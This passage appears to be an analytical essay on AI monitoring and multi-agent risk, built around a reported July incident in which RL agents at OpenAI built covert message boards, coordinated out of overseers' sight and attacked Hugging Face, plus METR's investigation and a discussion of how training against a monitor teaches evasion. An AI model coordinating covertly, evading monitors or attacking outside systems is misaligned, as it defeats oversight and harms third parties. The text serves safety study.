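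In response to the July incident, OpenAI extended automated review of models' written reasoning to reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Its monitoring had previously concentrated on coding agents that its staff used. OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for when to respond to bad behaviour by containing a model at once, correcting the problem during training or correcting it before the next run.

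OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers of detection: probes that read a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

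The same page discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitor. That incentive is a serious problem when training penalises whatever the monitor detects, because the monitor becomes another opponent. A model can then improve its score either by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. One precaution would be to keep a second monitor that never affects the reward, as researchers do when they test game-playing agents against opponents not used in training.

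OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledges that this documentation will be hard to make as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power, because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". "Level" here refers to capability in general, but multi-agent training poses a similar difficulty, because documentation based on today's behaviour may not cover the strategies that appear after more training.

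Outside evaluators have had much less access than the company itself. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July incident. They had about 1,300 agent transcripts. These were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced longer-term arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

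Some researchers argue for treating groups of agents as a separate problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) brought together dozens of researchers, including Joel Leibo and Edward Hughes, who helped propose the autocurriculum, and Adam Gleave, who worked on the KataGo attacks. The July incident illustrates why testing agents one at a time is not enough. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

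### Whether training taught the agents to cooperate

METR also found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. News outlets covered this finding in November 2026. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) describes an agent that questioned whether to give up its remaining running time, then agreed after others repeatedly encouraged it.

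METR's investigation does not establish whether training produced this cooperation, because it did not cover earlier incidents from training. OpenAI examined training and believes it contributed. The company trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool found their own ways to communicate during training, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks these agents were generalising from their experience with the tool.

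Its account also suggests how one behaviour may have led to another. Agents first left notes in shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they were not alone and began using the same places to collaborate. This collaboration could hardly have started this way without the notes, so the two behaviours look like a short behavioural stack. But OpenAI reconstructed the sequence from training records, and no one has confirmed it with a removal test.

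The willingness to take risks for the group is harder to explain. In the i24NEWS report, Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, offers three hypotheses. The agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable. They may have imitated the many examples of self-sacrifice in human writing. Or they may have trained for a shared reward, so that a loss for one agent could still benefit the group.

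Researchers could test these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the collaboration tool, then placing both in a secure copy of the evaluation. If only the models trained with the tool built a message board, the tool would be the likely cause. To test for agreeableness, researchers could give agents the same information about the benefits to the group but vary how hard other agents pressed them to help.

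### Whether early levels are useful warnings

The July incident supports the view that early levels can warn of later ones. Probing and serious unauthorised communication had become more common during training, and agents had already built one message board before the one that led to the attack. The title of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes the same point. The agents did not begin to attack Hugging Face until about three days after the first message on the main board on 8 July. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

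KataGo is evidence for the opposite view. It had improved steadily over years of training, and nothing in that record pointed to a weakness that amateurs could learn to exploit. Each time it later learned to defend against the known attacks, its results against them suggested that the problem was solved, until someone trained a new adversary that could beat it.

The two cases differ in what training had rewarded. OpenAI's agents had earned rewards for probing and for improvised communication, so these behaviours grew more common and showed up in the records. KataGo's opponents in self-play never used a cyclic attack, so its weakness never made it lose and didn't show up. Early levels therefore give the most warning of harmful behaviours that build on something training already rewards, and the least warning of behaviours that earn no reward until the opponents change. To find out what agents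 would do after such a change, an evaluator has to introduce an exploiter or a different environment.

The usefulness of a warning also depends on what people conclude from it. When OpenAI found the first message board, it treated the problem as a vulnerability to fix. It could also have concluded that agents with impossible tasks would keep looking for ways to communicate. The company still would not have known which method they would use next, but it would have had a reason to cut off every shared service before resuming training.
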